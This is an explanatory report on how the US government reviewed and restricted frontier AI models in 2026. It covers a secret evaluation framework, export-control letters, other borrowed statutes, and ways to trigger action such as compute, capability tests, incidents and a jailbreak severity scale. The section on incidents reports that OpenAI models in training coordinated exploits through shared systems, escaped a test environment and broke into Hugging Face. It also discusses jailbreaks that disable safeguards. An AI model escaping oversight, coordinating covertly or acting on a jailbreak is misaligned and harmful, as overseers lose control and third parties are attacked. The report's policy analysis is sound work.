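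Within two weeks, Protect Democracy had 132 pages from the White House science office, nearly all of them blanked out. Marcus (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions, the science office's director Michael Kratsios and the chief technology officer Ethan Klein. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 60 pages it had found for the narrower request.

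The government gave three grounds for withholding the framework: national security, a 2015 law that protects information about cyber threats, and the privacy of internal deliberation. The third fits poorly, because deliberation usually means drafts and advice that come before a decision, whereas the framework was finished and officials had explained it to companies in August. The national security ground is stronger if officials have properly classified the text. Axios noted in August that the order classifies the benchmark but does not do the same for the framework. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

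The government cited a draft executive order from 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing, as the legal authority for the framework, and withheld that draft as well. The absence of a later document may be harmless, since officials would need special powers only if they went beyond asking companies for favours.

Nobody had reported a release of the framework by 5 December 2026, so it is apparently still secret. It is separate from the accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September, which Trump posted online the same day. That accord commits the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and board committees that read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). On 3 December the companies and the chairs of Trump's AI task force agreed on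 deadlines for it, including one to hire the auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord covers how companies check themselves and doesn't describe how the government reviews their models, but its publication shows that the White House can publish a voluntary agreement with these companies when it wants to.

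### Why companies comply with a voluntary scheme

De Mooy thinks the companies have probably concluded that resisting would hurt them more than complying. They saw the June recall, in which Anthropic lost its two best models for more than two weeks after refusing a request. Even a company that doubts officials would do this again may prefer waiting a few weeks to taking a small risk of losing a product.

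Companies also gain from taking part because they can tell customers that a model has completed the government's review. De Mooy regards this as the main incentive officials can offer without a law that compels cooperation. The Congressional Research Service identifies closer work with the security agencies as another benefit, though companies would also face harder questions about how they built and trained their models. Access to government contracts might be another incentive, but Campus Technology reported that the administration had not confirmed any such conditions.

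Companies may sometimes comply because they agree with the government. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April before any official asked it to, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have warned that their newest models can be dangerous. A company that would have delayed a release anyway loses little by letting the government look at the model first. GPT-5.6 is better evidence of pressure, because OpenAI openly argued against the restriction but still accepted it.

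### Is it a licensing system in practice?

Conner (2026), in the *Lawfare* article *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". Under a licensing system, a company needs permission to act, an official can refuse it, and acting without it brings a penalty. The evidence that the US arrangement has these features is stronger for some than for others.

Companies waited for officials to clear named customers for early access. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) goes further and argues that the executive branch now chooses both which companies can release products and which customers get them. The records support the claim about customers much better than the claim about releases. GPT-5.6 reached the public after two weeks, and there is no known case of officials reviewing a finished model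 and refusing to allow its release.

It is harder to tell whether officials ever refuse a customer. Comparing the customer lists that companies submitted with the lists officials sent back would show this. If officials regularly removed names, they were issuing permits rather than only keeping a register. The government has both sets of lists and could publish the number of rejections without identifying anyone.

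No company is known to have launched a covered model without a review, so it is unclear what penalty, if any, would follow. The only punishment so far came through export law and applied to a company whose models were already on sale. A developer with a strong model and good lawyers might be able to skip the voluntary review without being punished, but after June, trying to do so would be a large risk.

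"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of early access to the best closed models, which affects a handful of developers. It has not been shown to describe public releases, and it does not describe open models, at least while they are exempt. Companies have less protection than they would under a real licence, because Executive Order 14409 does not guarantee that they can read the criteria, receive a decision or challenge it, as licence applicants normally can.

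### Confidentiality and the advantage of being in the room

The White House argues that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret and that its national security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar. An official added that the White House would not "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone. In the lawsuit, the government also cited commercial confidentiality, because the names of the trusted partners come from the developers' customer lists. This argument has merit, because developers would share less if their rivals could read those lists, and thieves could use a public register of everyone with a powerful hacking model to find places to steal it from.

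These reasons justify keeping the test questions and the names secret much better than they justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the way officials choose partners. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepts that some details of the tests should remain classified, but sees no good reason to hide definitions and criteria. The secrecy has also become less useful, because reporters had the main points within a day of the August meeting, so a foreign intelligence service can read them too. Those who still lack the exact wording are mostly American developers, customers and legislators.

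Smaller developers have the most specific complaint. A source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and smaller and open-source laboratories fear that customers will come to prefer closed models with government approval. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, relays the coalition's argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says. The agreement on A/B testing is the best evidence for this view. Three large companies read a draft, asked for a change and got it, while their competitors had no chance to ask for a different one.

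But the burden of the review falls on the large companies. They wait up to 30 days, hand over their most valuable product and answer the government's questions, while most small developers do none of this because their models are not powerful enough. No small company has publicly shown that it lost a customer or delayed a launch because of the framework. The evidence so far suggests that the large companies' advantage is that they know the rules and help to shape them, and this advantage may be modest.

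The problem would grow quickly if a smaller company caught up. A developer planning an expensive training run needs to know months ahead whether the finished model will face a review, what security it must provide, and whether its customers are likely to be approved. OpenAI can look up most of the answers, but a new competitor would have to ask the government. If the administration extends the framework to open models, many more developers would come under rules they had no chance to read or comment on.

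## The legal powers a government can use quickly

Companies go along with the voluntary review partly because of what officials could do to one that refused. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global reported. Congress has never passed a law that lets an official order an AI model off the market. Officials who want to act quickly therefore use statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as controlling exports, supplying the armed forces, imposing sanctions and keeping saboteurs out of military computers. Most of these statutes are poorly suited to a model that people use over the internet.

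### Export control and the is-informed letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone exports certain goods, software or technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations. Most of the restricted items appear on a published list, but BIS can also impose the requirement on one company by sending it an "is-informed" letter.

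According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. It does not publish them, though a public rule often follows. BIS can act quickly because it needs neither a public comment period nor the agreement of other departments. Skipping these steps suits a chip sale, because a seller given months of notice could ship the chips before the rule took effect, and a letter about one known buyer affects few other people.

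Exporting usually means shipping or transmitting something out of the country. But under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company also exports when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency, and lawyers call it a deemed export. For example, a California laboratory that shows a controlled chip design to an engineer from India has exported the design to India. BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", who include refugees. Because of this rule, the June order could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff.

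### The two provisions behind the June letter

Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the licence requirement. One was a military-intelligence regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the bureau require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an "unacceptable risk" that a military-intelligence service of a listed country will get the item, or that someone will use it for such a service. The list includes China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea.

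The definitions are narrow. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence end use means developing, operating or repairing certain military items in support of such an organisation, or building something into those items. Neither definition would cover a criminal gang that used Fable to break into a bank, or an ordinary Chinese company.

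Lutnick nevertheless applied the licence requirement to every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that the models' reported hacking abilities give the risk finding some factual basis, but reports no known precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground. The government could answer that the regulation also covers diversion. For example, a Chinese officer could evade a ban limited to the listed countries by opening an account through a company in Singapore. This is a serious argument when the provider cannot tell who its users are, but it is hard to see how every use by every foreigner amounts to "specific exports".

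The regulation gives a company little protection once it receives a letter. Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but officials review these applications with a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement was close to a ban. The regulation sets no end date, does not require BIS to tell Congress, and does not say which official must sign. BIS's rules on foreign-made products do name two officials who can give such notices, and they require written confirmation within two working days of an oral notice. Section 744.22 does let BIS publish a notice in the Federal Register instead of writing privately, so the law did not require Lutnick to keep his order secret.

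His other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which requires the Commerce Secretary to control the export of emerging technologies and allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". That plainly permits an is-informed letter, but only for technology that the government has already identified under subsection (a).

To identify a technology, the President leads a process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, which must decide that the technology is essential to national security. They must consider whether other countries are developing it, whether controls would slow American development, and whether controls would keep it from spreading abroad. The process must include a public comment period. Fable had been on sale for three days when Lutnick wrote, so the government could not have completed this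 process for Fable by name. The letter would meet the condition only if an earlier round had identified a wider category that included the model. The four members of the U.S. House of Representatives who wrote to Lutnick in June asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the process and, if not, why it thought it didn't have to.

The order may be valid despite the missing step, because section 744.22 does not require that step and Lutnick could rely on that section alone. But both provisions apply only to exports, so the order's validity also depends on whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model.

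### Whether using a model counts as an export

Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that export law developed around transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. With a model that anyone can use at any time, officials might treat at least three things as the item: its weights, its answers and access to the running system. Rozenshtein treats each as the basis for a separate legal theory, and the theories are not equally strong.

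Export controls apply most clearly to a model's weights, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Sending the weights abroad, or giving them to a foreign employee, looks like an ordinary transfer of technology. But the weights of a hosted model stay on the company's servers, so a control on them would restrict Anthropic's foreign engineers but not its foreign customers.

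The Biden administration did put weights on the control list. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. In May 2025, BIS announced that it intended to rescind the rule and would not enforce it (Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*). The rule is usually described as rescinded, but guidance from BIS (2026) a year later still referred to a "non-enforcement policy". Even if BIS had enforced the rule, it would not have settled the June dispute, because it covered weights and not the use of a model.

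To control access, the government has to go against its own earlier advice. BIS has published three advisory opinions on cloud computing, and companies have relied on them for years.

- **2009.** A company that rents out computing power is not exporting, because it ships no software or technology to the user. It therefore does not have to ask customers their nationality, BIS (2009) concluded.
- **2011.** A cloud provider is not the exporter of its customers' data, so it does not need deemed-export licences for foreign technicians who might see that data.
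- **2014.** A foreign customer who runs a program on an American server, without downloading it, receives no export of software, according to BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014).

DeButts (2014) concluded from the three opinions that companies could sell cloud software and storage abroad without export authorisation. A Fable user seems to be in the same position as the customer in the 2014 opinion. The user types a request and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the design or the source code.

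Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS has read the word "release" narrowly since 2016. Under the rule BIS issued that year, technology is released to a foreigner only when it is actually revealed to them, and being able to reach it is not enough. On this reading, Commerce had no power to cut off foreigners in the United States who merely used the model.

The government's strongest reply comes from the 2014 opinion, in which BIS wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context" even though no software was exported. The customers in those opinions mostly got their own data back after processing, but a model's answer can contain information the customer never had. The 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. If someone abroad uses Fable to get instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, Anthropic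 has sent that person controlled technology, just as if an engineer had emailed the instructions. BIS also warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations, and the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that the first two opinions covered only a narrow range of situations.

This argument holds for dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves. He did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone make. Most answers contain no controlled technology, such as when a Canadian lawyer asks Fable to summarise a contract. Rozenshtein thinks the government could justify a ban on all foreign use only as a preventive measure, on the grounds that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about Amazon's bypass.

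Officials could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The comparison works well for foreigners inside the United States but less well for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export.

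The exception for published material also weakens the government's case. The regulations don't cover technology that a company has made available to the public without restricting its further spread, for example through subscriptions open to anyone. If using Fable reveals its technology, Anthropic had arguably published that technology to every subscriber by 12 June, and if it doesn't, there was no release. Officials could reply that Anthropic did restrict the technology's spread, because its terms of use forbid customers to copy the model. Anthropic couldn't use this exception for Mythos 5, which it never offered to the public.

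Congress has considered closing the gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring's law-firm summary, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026), and the bill was still waiting in the Senate at the end of June. It would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items if the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorses the bill because it "closes a dangerous loophole". This is useful evidence that people in Washington saw a gap in the law in January, but it isn't conclusive. A vote in one chamber in 2026 cannot change the meaning of a 2018 Act, and legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

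BIS may already have had a better tool. Another regulation, section 744.6, restricts what Americans do for certain foreign users, including services that involve no export. In 2009 BIS warned cloud companies that they could break this rule by knowingly helping a foreign missile programme. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) extended the rule to cover support for military intelligence. BIS could have sent Anthropic a letter under section 744.6 telling it to keep Chinese and Russian military intelligence off its models, without anyone having to decide whether an answer is an export. The letter would have been much narrower than the order Lutnick sent and would not have taken Fable offline for everyone.

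No court has ruled on the June order. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, argued that it exceeded both the export statute and the emergency economic statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once Fable returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. On the arguments so far, the order was probably lawful for weights held by foreign staff, plausibly lawful for answers that contain controlled technology, and probably unlawful as a ban on all foreign use. If BIS wants to control such models, Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category on the control list, known as 0Y521, in which the bureau could publish the technical features that concern it so that every developer could read the same rule.

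### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get what it needed from industry. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. Two of its powers matter for AI, though neither is mainly meant for stopping an activity.

One is the power to demand information. The President can require companies to produce records, answer questions and give testimony if this helps to enforce or administer the Act. Officials must first define the purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. They normally cannot publish information that the President deems confidential. President Biden relied on this power for the reporting duty in his 2023 order. The power applies to a hosted model as well as it does to a factory, because test results and security plans are ordinary records.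 It was less clear that the power could support a duty as broad as Biden's, which applied continuously to a whole class of companies. President Trump repealed the duty before any court had considered the question.

The Defense Production Act also lets the government compel production. If the President finds it necessary or appropriate for national defence, the government can require a supplier to fill its order before others. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Act to make the company supply its models without its usual restrictions on use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He did not carry out the threat, so no judge has decided whether the Act allows this.

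Anthropic has a good argument that it could reject a priority order to supply its model for military uses that its usage policy bans. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could say that its usage policy is one of those terms, and that a model retrained to drop its safeguards would be a new product. The government could reply that a ban on certain military uses is not a sales term like price or delivery, and that it wanted only the model Anthropic had already built.

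The Act also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities. Officials could try to use this clause to reserve a powerful model for hospitals, banks and power companies, much as they did informally with trusted partners. But Congress intended the clause for managing shortages, not for keeping dangerous products from the public. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting that market. A hosted model isn't scarce in this sense, since the company can serve more customers by adding computers.

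### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

American sanctions mostly rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The President can then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The President must consult Congress beforehand where possible, report to it immediately afterwards, and report again at least every six months. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control usually carries out the sanctions.

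This law avoids the argument over what counts as an export. It can cover services, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. Because the threat must have a foreign source, the law is better suited to dealing with a foreign government that misuses an American model than with a weak safeguard in the model. It also gives the government no clear power over an American company's American customers.

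Its main obstacle is the Berman Amendment, an exemption that bars the President from using the Act to regulate or prohibit trade in informational materials such as books, films and news, in any format. Two federal courts relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok. Legion argued that Fable's answers were informational materials too. But the Treasury reads the exemption as protecting only material that already exists at the time of the transaction, and a model writes its answer after the customer asks. Exploit code might also fall outside the exemption, which leaves room for some export controls.

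Section 4817, one of Lutnick's two grounds, forbids the Commerce Secretary to control any technology that this exemption covers. The government would therefore have faced the same argument about Fable's answers under that section. Harvard Law Review describes the exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack, but of the two grounds, this is true only of section 744.22.

Officials might instead use an emergency already declared. Trump's Executive Order 13873 of 2019 declared one over foreign threats to American communications technology. The order mainly lets the Commerce Department keep foreign technology out of the country, so it would be an odd basis for stopping the export of an American model.

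In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. The ruling does little to protect an AI company from a ban on serving foreign customers, because the Act expressly lets the President "prohibit" transactions. It would matter more if officials tried something the Act doesn't mention, such as charging a fee for permission to release a model.

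### Statutes on supply-chain risk

Two other statutes let the government keep a risky supplier out of its own systems. Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, the Defense Secretary can exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as the computers that control weapons or carry intelligence. This requires a risk that "an adversary may sabotage" such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it to spy on or disrupt it.

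The Secretary must consult procurement officials, and the department's intelligence chief must assess the risk. The Secretary must then find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Congress must also receive a notice that discusses the alternatives. The statute gives the supplier no right to a hearing beforehand, probably because Congress expected most targets to be hostile foreigners.

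In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set limits on this power in Anthropic's case against its designation. The judge held that the statute covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly over contract terms. Hegseth's written statement that less intrusive measures were unavailable was not enough, because the record contained no discussion of any. The statute also gives the Secretary no power to exclude a company from other agencies or to order every defence contractor to stop dealing with it.

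The judge also ruled that the Constitution normally requires the government to notify an American company, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company answer in writing before labeling it a security risk. The government can skip these steps only if it shows a specific need for haste. The ruling does not concern export letters, but a company that receives one could try the same argument. The government would have a better answer in a case like June's, where officials feared that people were about to misuse a model that was already public.

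The other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, lets the head of any federal agency exclude a supplier from that agency's technology purchases. The risk can come from "any person", not only an adversary, so it may be easier to prove. But the supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to object, although the agency can delay the notice if the need is urgent. Anthropic is challenging its exclusion under this law in a separate case (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*). In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued (CGTN, 2026).

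Both statutes control what the government buys, so neither can take a model off the market. If an agency stops using a dangerous model, everyone else can still use it.

### The powers compared

| Power | Finding it requires | Who signs | Who must be told | Fit with a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b) | Unacceptable risk that military intelligence in a listed country will benefit | BIS, no specific official named | The company | Good for weights, doubtful for ordinary use |
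| Interim export control, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) | Technology already identified as essential to national security | Commerce Secretary | The company, and Congress every 180 days | The same, with informational materials exempt |
| Defense Production Act, information | The inquiry serves the Act and no agency has adequate data | President or a delegate | The company | Good, but stops nothing |
| Defense Production Act, production | Necessary or appropriate for national defence | President or a delegate | The company | Can demand supply, poor for stopping a release |
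| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | National emergency over a threat with a foreign source | President, then usually the Treasury | Congress, at once and every six months | Covers services to foreigners, with informational materials exempt |
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | An adversary may sabotage a national security system, and milder measures will not do | Defense Secretary | Congress | Affects only certain military purchases |
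| 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Any person may sabotage or manipulate the technology, and milder measures will not do | Head of the agency | The supplier and Congress | Affects only that agency's purchases |

### The safeguards that come with a borrowed law

A statute written for another purpose can bring the wrong safeguards. Congress left a hearing out of section 3252 because it was thinking of foreign saboteurs, and when officials used the law against an American company, a judge had to rely on the Constitution to require one. The secrecy of an is-informed letter makes sense for one shipment to one buyer, but much less sense when thousands of customers are about to lose a service and have no right to be heard. None of the powers requires officials to test the model, although the June dispute was mostly about what the model could do.

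But some of the borrowed safeguards are good. Section 4817 requires officials to ask whether other countries are developing the same technology and whether a control would work. To answer those questions seriously in June, officials would have had to consider the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which found the same flaws as Fable did in Anthropic's later tests. The section also allows for speed, because once the government has publicly identified a technology, it can impose an interim control by letter. Section 3252 requires officials to consider milder measures first, as any law on AI models ought to do. In both cases, the trouble came more from officials apparently not following the safeguards than from the safeguards themselves.

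The findings are a more consistent problem. An official who borrows a law has to justify the decision by the danger that law covers, even if their actual worry is something else. In June the officials' main complaint was a jailbreak, but Lutnick's letter was about foreign military intelligence.

A law written for another purpose can also apply to the wrong people. Lutnick's letter covered only foreigners, so a company that checked its users' nationality could have complied and still sold the model to every American, including any who wanted to use the bypass for a crime.

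## Deciding that a model is dangerous enough to act on

None of the statutes that officials borrowed in 2026 sets out how to measure the danger of an AI model. Bailey wrote in July that the United States had no reliable way to measure it, no agreed process for acting on the result and no institution built for either job. Such a process needs a trigger, the finding or event that makes officials look at a model. The trigger can be the amount of computing used to train the model, its score on a test of dangerous abilities, or a report that something has gone wrong. A developer can estimate the computing before training begins, but testers have to wait until there is a model to test, and most incidents happen after release.

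### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Engineers estimate it as roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the model. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those count in the estimate.

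Take a model with a trillion active parameters (10¹²) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10¹³):

6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

This model is over both of the best-known thresholds. The EU's AI Act treats models above 10²⁵ operations as posing a systemic risk by default, and President Biden's repealed order required reports above 10²⁶. But if the developer had stopped training at 16 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the American threshold, and the model would have been almost as capable.

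A compute threshold still has advantages. The developer knows before training whether the rule will apply, and the data centre's operator can check how much compute was used. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, acknowledges these strengths but concludes that compute works best as an easily applied first filter.

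One reason is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a developer could match the example model a year later with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under the American threshold. At the fastest rate, 2 × 10²⁴ would be enough, which is also under the European threshold.

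Developers also improve a model after its main training run. They fine-tune it on selected examples or reward it for solving problems, and De Mooy points out that these steps can change what a model can do without pushing it over the compute threshold. They can also let the finished model work longer on each question, which uses no training compute. Distillation can keep a model under the threshold too, because the copying model's total may leave out the compute used to train the original.

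Officials could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but they would then catch more and more harmless models. The EU instead lets the regulator also consider factors such as test results and the number of business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a risky model below the threshold.

### Tested capability and the baseline comparison

A test of what a model can do measures the danger much more directly. Its main drawback is that a developer may have spent a fortune on training before learning that the rule applies. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that results also vary with the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the tester's skill. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, but a failure may only reflect poor testing.

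A high test score is also not enough to show that a model is dangerous. Testers need to compare the model against a baseline to measure what it adds to the tools people already have. How much it adds depends on who is using it. CSIS wants testers to name the harm and the person who might cause it, and to identify which obstacle the model removes and which obstacles remain. They should also ask whether defenders gain from the same ability.

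In biology, whether a model looks dangerous can depend on the test. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the practical steps. An official who had seen only the first result would probably want to restrict a model that an official who had seen only the second would leave alone.

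Without a baseline, a restriction looks arbitrary because nobody can say what it prevents. If five other models on the market can do the same thing, an attacker can use one of them instead. The company that loses its product can't tell what it would have to change, and its competitors have to guess whether they are next. Anthropic argued in June that other models had the same ability, and the Commerce Department never published a comparison that could answer that argument.

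Developers can misuse the baseline too. Suppose each new model is 10% more dangerous than the best one already on sale. No single release adds much, but after five releases the danger has grown by 61%. Officials can guard against this by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, such as two years earlier.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that a hacking ability that is advanced today may later become routine defensive practice. A capability threshold therefore needs a review date, or it will eventually restrict models for doing what ordinary security software does.

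### Reported incidents

Incident reports can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had used shared company systems to coordinate exploits weeks earlier. OpenAI found out when this caused an outage. It fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents had rebuilt the channel they used to coordinate. If the company had been required to report the outage, officials could have started asking questions before the attack on Hugging Face.

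Incident reporting can reveal a danger only after something has gone wrong, and companies don't always report. Bommasani and colleagues found some evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as it is for bad reactions to vaccines. They recommend starting with a short, narrowly defined list of harms, because regulators in other fields have asked for too much and overlooked serious cases among the trivial ones. Developers would have to report these harms, and users could report them voluntarily.

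A report is also only an allegation, so someone has to check it. The June report came by telephone from another company. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, proposes a standing process run by CAISI and the NSA. Their staff would reproduce the reported jailbreak, try variations on it, run it against other companies' models and rate its severity before anyone chose a response. Testing other companies' models would give officials the baseline comparison they lacked in June.

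The three triggers work better together than any does alone. Officials can use compute to choose which models to test, use the test results to choose which ones to restrict, and reconsider a model that passed if there is an incident.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The existence of a jailbreak is a poor trigger for government action, because nearly every model has one. British government testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Officials need to know how bad a particular jailbreak is.

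In early July Anthropic published a draft of the scale it had begun to develop with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain.** How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth.** How many different attacks does it work for? A jailbreak that helps with only one software flaw scores zero.
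- **Ease of weaponisation.** How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability.** How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, the assessors stop scoring and put the jailbreak in the lowest level. Otherwise they add up the four scores to get a level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessors may raise the level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if no fix was likely soon, or if combining it with another jailbreak made it more dangerous.

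Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have scored high because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an example from the top of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack.

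The scale would be most useful as part of a response ladder. Anthropic has not said what a government should do at each level. CNAS, which uses a similar set of four questions, lists responses of increasing strength without tying them to Anthropic's levels. The two fit together easily, as in this illustration:

| Level | Anthropic's label | Possible government response |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Informational | Record it and take no action |
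| CJS-1 | Low | Ask the developer to patch the jailbreak |
| CJS-2 | Medium | Require a wider correction of the safeguards, then retest |
| CJS-3 | High | Limit access to users with a verified identity until the fix works |
| CJS-4 | Critical | Cut off public access until the fix works |

With a ladder like this, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could still have disagreed in June about the score, but other people could have checked it, and the two sides would not have had to argue about what it meant for the product.

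The June dispute also shows a weakness in the draft. Because weaker models found the same flaws, the bypass would probably score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. An assessor who stops there might never find out whether the same wording unlocks the more dangerous abilities that officials feared. Testers should therefore try the technique on harder tasks before they score the gain. The rule is reasonable, but it matters that Anthropic wrote it and that it would have cleared Anthropic's own product.

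Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it rates will lack credibility, and would prefer an independent standards group to run it. The newsletter also points to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as a warning. CVSS has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for almost two decades, and organisations used the scores to decide what to repair first. But a score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected computer, and the US government has stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS. Scoring jailbreaks has the same problem, because a jailbreak that works on a shop's customer-service chatbot matters much less than one that works on an agent that controls a company's servers.

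The scale also covers only hacking by people who trick a model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without a jailbreak, so officials would need another scale for models that cause harm by themselves.

### What a positive test means

Suppose that 5% of the models sent for testing are truly dangerous. The test detects 90% of the dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10% of the safe ones. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the error rates of a real test for dangerous abilities. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

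| | Truly dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Test negative | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

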